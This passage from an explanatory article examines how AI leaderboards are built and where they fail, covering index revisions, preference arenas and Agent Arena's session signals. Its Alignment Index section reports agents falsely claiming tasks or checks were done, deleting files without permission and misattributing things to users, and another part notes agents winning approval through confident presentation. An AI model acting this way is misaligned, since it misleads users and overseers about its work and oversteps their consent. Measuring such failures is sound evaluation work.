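| 4.1 | June | IFBench removed, two agent tests replaced | 20% |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond removed | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | Two agent tests replaced | 45% |
| 5.0 | October | Three tests removed, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt replaced with harder sets | 60% |

Every test in the January version has since been revised or removed. In June, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. It kept running IFBench on new releases, which is sensible because a test that is too easy for the best models may still distinguish between smaller and cheaper ones.

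Frequent changes to an index make it almost meaningless to compare scores from different versions. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the index in August and 51 on version 4.3 in September. GPT-5.2 had led the index in January with 51, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The two scores of 51 alone would suggest that Claude Opus 5 was no better than a model from the previous year.

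Changing the tests can also change the gaps between models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.0. The gap probably grew because the new tests are harder or cover skills that the leading closed models are better at. If it had grown because open models were trained on the public tests, it would probably be widest on the new private ones, but it was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private.

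Some changes to a test make the gaps between scores look larger without adding information. For version 5.0, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 questions in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models would have solved all 30 removed questions, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%. The gap is 11 points on the shorter set and 6 on the full set, but it represents the same four or five questions. Dropping the easy questions saves money, but only new hard ones would make the comparison more precise.

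Hard new questions are scarce. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for building meaningful tests of the best models. Maintainers also have to decide when to change their tests. Artificial Analysis held back changes in 2026 to keep its index stable while companies released major models, then brought some forward in September because progress was so fast.

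Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5.0 of its main index. According to the company's *AI Trends*, the Progress Index uses item response theory to track general capability across the company's tests. The company can now change the main index whenever its tests saturate, while the Progress Index keeps old and new models on one scale. That scale depends on running enough models on both the old and new tests, so the company has to keep running some tests after it stops using them to rank the leading models.

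## How can preference rankings be made more trustworthy?

Arena's main weaknesses are that little is known about who votes and that voters have little reason to check an answer before choosing it. Some platforms therefore recruit different voters, others collect votes while people do their own work, and Arena's newest leaderboard doesn't use votes. These changes don't limit how many private variants a developer can test. That would require stricter disclosure rules.

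### Choosing the voters

A model's win rate depends on the mix of people voting. Suppose 60% of people under 40 prefer model A to model B, but only 45% of older people do. On a website where 80% of voters are under 40, model A wins 57% of the votes, a lead of about 49 Arena points. In a country where only 40% of adults are under 40, model A would win 51%, a lead of about 7 points. Researchers who know each voter's age can correct for this by weighting the votes so that each age group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

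Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, used a representative panel to rank models in its 2025 HUMAINE study. More than 23,000 people in the United States and Britain, drawn from 22 demographic groups, talked to pairs of anonymous models, 28 in all. Prolific then weighted the results to match census figures. Preferences differed more by age than by any other characteristic, and some models' ranks shifted substantially from one age group to another. But Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, as it did on Arena's text leaderboard for much of that summer.

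HUMAINE also asked about separate qualities. Participants called a tie only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. An ordinary chat probably gives people little evidence for judging those qualities. Paid participants may also have no real problem to solve, which makes them worse judges of whether an answer was useful. Prolific profits if AI developers conclude that they need representative panels, so it had an interest in finding that demographics matter.

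Scale AI, which sells human-labelled data to AI developers, launched a similar leaderboard called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Its voters come from Scale's network of contributors in more than 100 countries, and readers can filter the ranking by traits such as age, education and profession. Scale has a more direct conflict of interest than Prolific because Meta, whose models compete on such leaderboards, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025.

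Arena's expert category selects prompts instead of people, so a patient's question may count as expert-level if it repeats terms from a hospital letter. TechCrunch reported that Claude was leading Arena's expert leaderboards for legal and medical uses. From this, a law firm can conclude that people with legal questions liked Claude's answers, but not that lawyers found them correct.

Hiring experts to compare models is expensive. Arena's voters are unpaid, while a doctor, lawyer or PhD from the recruiting company Mercor costs $60 to $200 an hour, according to Sacra. If each comparison takes four minutes, as it did for the graduate students who checked Arena's early votes, it would cost $4 to $13. Detecting a 15-point gap between two models takes about 4,200 direct comparisons, so an expert panel would cost roughly $17,000 to $56,000 per pair.

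### Voting on one's own work

People may judge more carefully when they need the result. Copilot Arena, an academic project from 2025, added battles to a code editor. As a programmer typed, two anonymous models each suggested how to continue, and the programmer could accept one suggestion or ignore both. The researchers served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models but collected only about 11,000 votes. Their ranking differed from those of existing evaluations, and they attributed the difference to the more realistic tasks. Preferences varied a good deal with the kind of task but little with the programming language.

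On SciArena, a platform from the Allen Institute for AI and university partners, models answer scientific questions at length, citing the literature, and researchers compare the answers. When SciArena opened in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranked first there, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on Arena's text leaderboard.

The most detailed example is DSArena, a platform for data-analysis reports run by Sun and colleagues. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, with a 95% interval of 73 to 196. This gap is far larger than those at the top of Arena's text leaderboard, so two thousand votes were enough to establish a leader.

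Voters could tick reasons for their choice. Of the 1,751 votes with a reason, 61% had completeness ticked, 48% accuracy and 32% better charts. Claude Opus 5 also came first when Sun and colleagues counted only the votes with completeness or charts ticked, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first on those with accuracy ticked. A buyer who cares mostly about correct figures might therefore prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it came second overall.

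Extra words had no clear effect on these votes once the researchers held other features and the models' strengths constant. But an increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68, which would give a 63% win rate between equally strong models. Tables and a longer running time helped nearly as much. Running time may have helped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came third with a median of 19 minutes, compared with 11 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

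Users did not reliably choose the more correct report, even when working with their own data. In 37 comparisons, three AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 15 of them. The sample is too small to distinguish this from a coin toss, and the result depends on the AI judges' assessment of correctness, but it gives no sign that users put correctness first.

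DSArena also lets users pick one of the two models, although it hides which model wrote each report. Users who know the chosen model's habits may recognise its report. Arena reduces this problem by choosing both models itself.

The top two models on DSArena, a specialised ranking, were in the same order on Arena's broader leaderboard for agents in August. Copilot Arena is better evidence that a ranking can change with the setting, though its ten models were from an earlier generation.

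### Agent Arena and its causal method

In Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, a user gives a single agent a job, such as building a website, and works with it for as long as the job takes, so there are no battles. The agent consists of a main model, which directs the work, and a harness, the software that connects the model to tools such as web search. Arena picks the main model at random and, according to its guide How to use Agent Mode on Arena, doesn't reveal the model's name even after the user gives feedback.

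In place of votes, Arena extracts signals from the record of each session. The first version of the leaderboard combined five:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval.
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether the user wrote more praise than complaints.
- **Steerability:** whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it.
- **Bash recovery:** how quickly the agent recovered from a faulty command in bash, a text interface for running programs.
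- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse a model does than the average model. With M models, the effect of model m is

effect(m) = average outcome with m − (1/M) × Σ (average outcome with each model)

Suppose three models take part and the only signal is confirmed success.

| Model | Sessions | Success rate | Effect |
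|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 70% | +10 points |
| B | 3,000 | 60% | 0 |
| C | 1,000 | 50% | −10 points |

The three success rates average 60%, so A's effect is +10 percentage points. The success rate across all 10,000 sessions is 65% because A handled most of them, and A would be only 5 points better than that figure. Weighting each model equally in the baseline keeps traffic from affecting the result. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight so that the scores stay current as models and tasks change.

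Adding a fourth model with an 80% success rate raises the average to 65% and lowers A's effect to +5, although A hasn't changed. So scores from different months are hard to compare. Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 an overall effect of +12.19% on 13 August, and a later table, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, gives Claude Opus 5.5 +20.35%. The newer model may well be better, but the 8-point difference doesn't measure how much better it is.

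Random assignment is the method's main strength. If people chose their own models, professional programmers might save an expensive one for their hardest bugs, which would lower its success rate. With random assignment, every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks, apart from luck. Arena also recorded a large number of tasks, 160,480 in one week around the launch, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research.

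Arena can in principle randomise every part of the agent, but its rankings so far vary only the main model. They therefore measure how models perform in Arena's harness, which may differ from the one a company uses. In September, Arena tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses for coding and found that the harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

### What random assignment can't fix

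Random assignment makes a comparison fair only if every session is counted. Two of the original signals covered only some sessions, and a model's own mistakes determined which ones.

Steerability originally counted only what happened after a correction. Suppose model A needs correcting on 10 tasks out of 100 and fixes 5, while model B needs correcting on 40 and fixes 28. B scores 70% and A scores 50%, even though B leaves 12 users with unfixed mistakes and A leaves 5. On 30 September, Arena extended the score to every turn it could judge, so that getting things right the first time also counts. Arena said the newest leading models need fewer corrections, which the old score didn't credit.

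Bash recovery had the same flaw, since a model that never issued a faulty command got no credit. It also counted any successful command after a failure as a recovery, even if the two were unrelated, and its rules for detecting failures sometimes flagged searches that had correctly found nothing. On 12 October Arena replaced it with Bash Reliability, which measures the number of failures per command. An AI judge now decides what counts as a failure. Many models' scores shifted, although the models and the sessions were the same.

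Confirmed success, since renamed Task Completion, still depends on which users click. Suppose two models each complete 60 of 100 tasks. If every user of the first model clicks, it scores 60%. If half of the second model's 40 disappointed users leave without clicking, it scores 60 out of 80, or 75%. Arena may also switch models mid-session if a response is likely to fail. If it then dropped the session or credited it to the replacement, models that often break down would look better than they are.

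Developers can also optimise for these signals. An agent that presents its work with great confidence may receive praise and approval before the user has tested anything, just as a confident answer can win a battle.

Arena must also choose how to weight the signals, and no experiment can settle that choice. By 18 November it had dropped tool hallucination from the overall score and weighted the remaining four signals equally, at 25% each instead of 20%. But a user who wants a finished website may not care how many commands failed along the way. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on more than a million sessions up to 22 November, shows how much the weights can matter.

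| Model and setting | Coding Index | Task Completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is 107 points ahead on the index, but the three Claude models are practically level on Task Completion. Its lead must come from the other three signals, and someone who only wants the job done could pay a quarter of the price. (These scores resemble ordinary Arena scores, but there are no battles behind them, so a 107-point lead doesn't correspond to a particular win rate.)

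### The Alignment Index

Users can approve a task that the agent never finished if they believe its claim that the task is complete. Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, checks agent sessions for these false claims, called deceptive completion. It also checks for unauthorised actions, which go beyond what the user asked for or allowed, and false attribution, which means attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts.

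The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Arena still found leading models deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they hadn't.

The word "deceptive" is stronger than the definition, which would also cover an agent that mistook an unfinished task for a finished one. It is also hard to rank models on rare failures. An average of about 3,300 sessions per model is enough to compare common failures, but if one model fails in 1% of sessions and another in 1.3%, they have 33 and 43 failures, a difference that chance could easily produce. The index is better for finding models with serious problems than for ranking the best ones.

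Since July 2026, Arena has also let readers of its ordinary text and search leaderboards switch on an adjustment for factual accuracy. This should reduce the advantage of answers that are pleasant but wrong, and it moves part of the judgement from voters to whatever method checks the facts.

### Rankings by category and by user

Arena added categories to its agent leaderboard in August 2026, arguing that a single list was no longer enough because people give agents such varied work. It now publishes separate indexes for knowledge work, coding and chat, and shows each model's cost next to its score.

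Rankings can be made even narrower, for a single prompt or a single person. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a 2025 paper from Arena's founders and their colleagues, describes a model that takes a prompt and predicts the Bradley–Terry scores other models would get from votes on that prompt alone. Averaging these predictions over one person's past prompts produces a personal leaderboard. The researchers also used the predictions to build a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted score. The router reached first place on Arena in January 2025.

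A ranking based on prompts would help someone who mostly asks about tax law, but it wouldn't distinguish between two tax lawyers who want answers of different lengths. Matching people's tastes more closely can also favour models with lower benchmark scores, as it did in the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues.

Arena now runs its own router for agents, Max, and reports that it performs as well as the leading models on Agent Arena at 37% lower cost. Arena therefore has its own product on a leaderboard whose signals and weights it sets.

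### Do these rankings predict results at work?

Nobody has shown that any of these rankings predicts which model people will keep using, or how well their work with it turns out. The router's success comes closest, but it shows only that past votes predict later votes on the same site. Copilot Arena records whether a programmer accepted code, but the programmer may delete that code an hour later. Agent Arena collects signals only during the session, before a client has seen the website or an accountant has checked the spreadsheet.

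A company could test this by giving randomly chosen teams different models for a few months, then comparing how much work they finished and how much they had to redo. Arena could run a smaller test with what it already has. It assigns models at random, so it could check whether code from higher-ranked models is more likely to stay in users' projects. Since August, Agent Mode has been able to send changes to users' projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

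### What the changes cost

Splitting a ranking leaves fewer votes for each part. If 5.5% of Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,255 text votes came from expert-level prompts, it would have about 234 expert votes and an interval of about ±44 points, wider than the gap between first and tenth place. Splitting those votes again by profession or age would leave very few in each group. Even with a million coding sessions, Arena left ten of the 69 models off its cost chart because they had too few sessions with a measured cost.

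Predictions from AutoEvals could fill some of these gaps, but they rely on the assumption that a small group's tastes follow patterns in the existing votes. Collecting more data from the group itself requires paying experts or waiting for volunteers.

Outsiders also find it harder to check rankings based on real work. Prolific released HUMAINE's data, and anyone with a list of Arena votes can recalculate the scores. But an agent session may contain a company's code or a user's private files, and since October 2026 users have been able to connect their Gmail and Google Drive. When Arena redefined its signals that autumn, it promised to publish recalculated scores. Outsiders can use those to see which models moved, but they would need the sessions to check whether the AI judge classified a failed command correctly.
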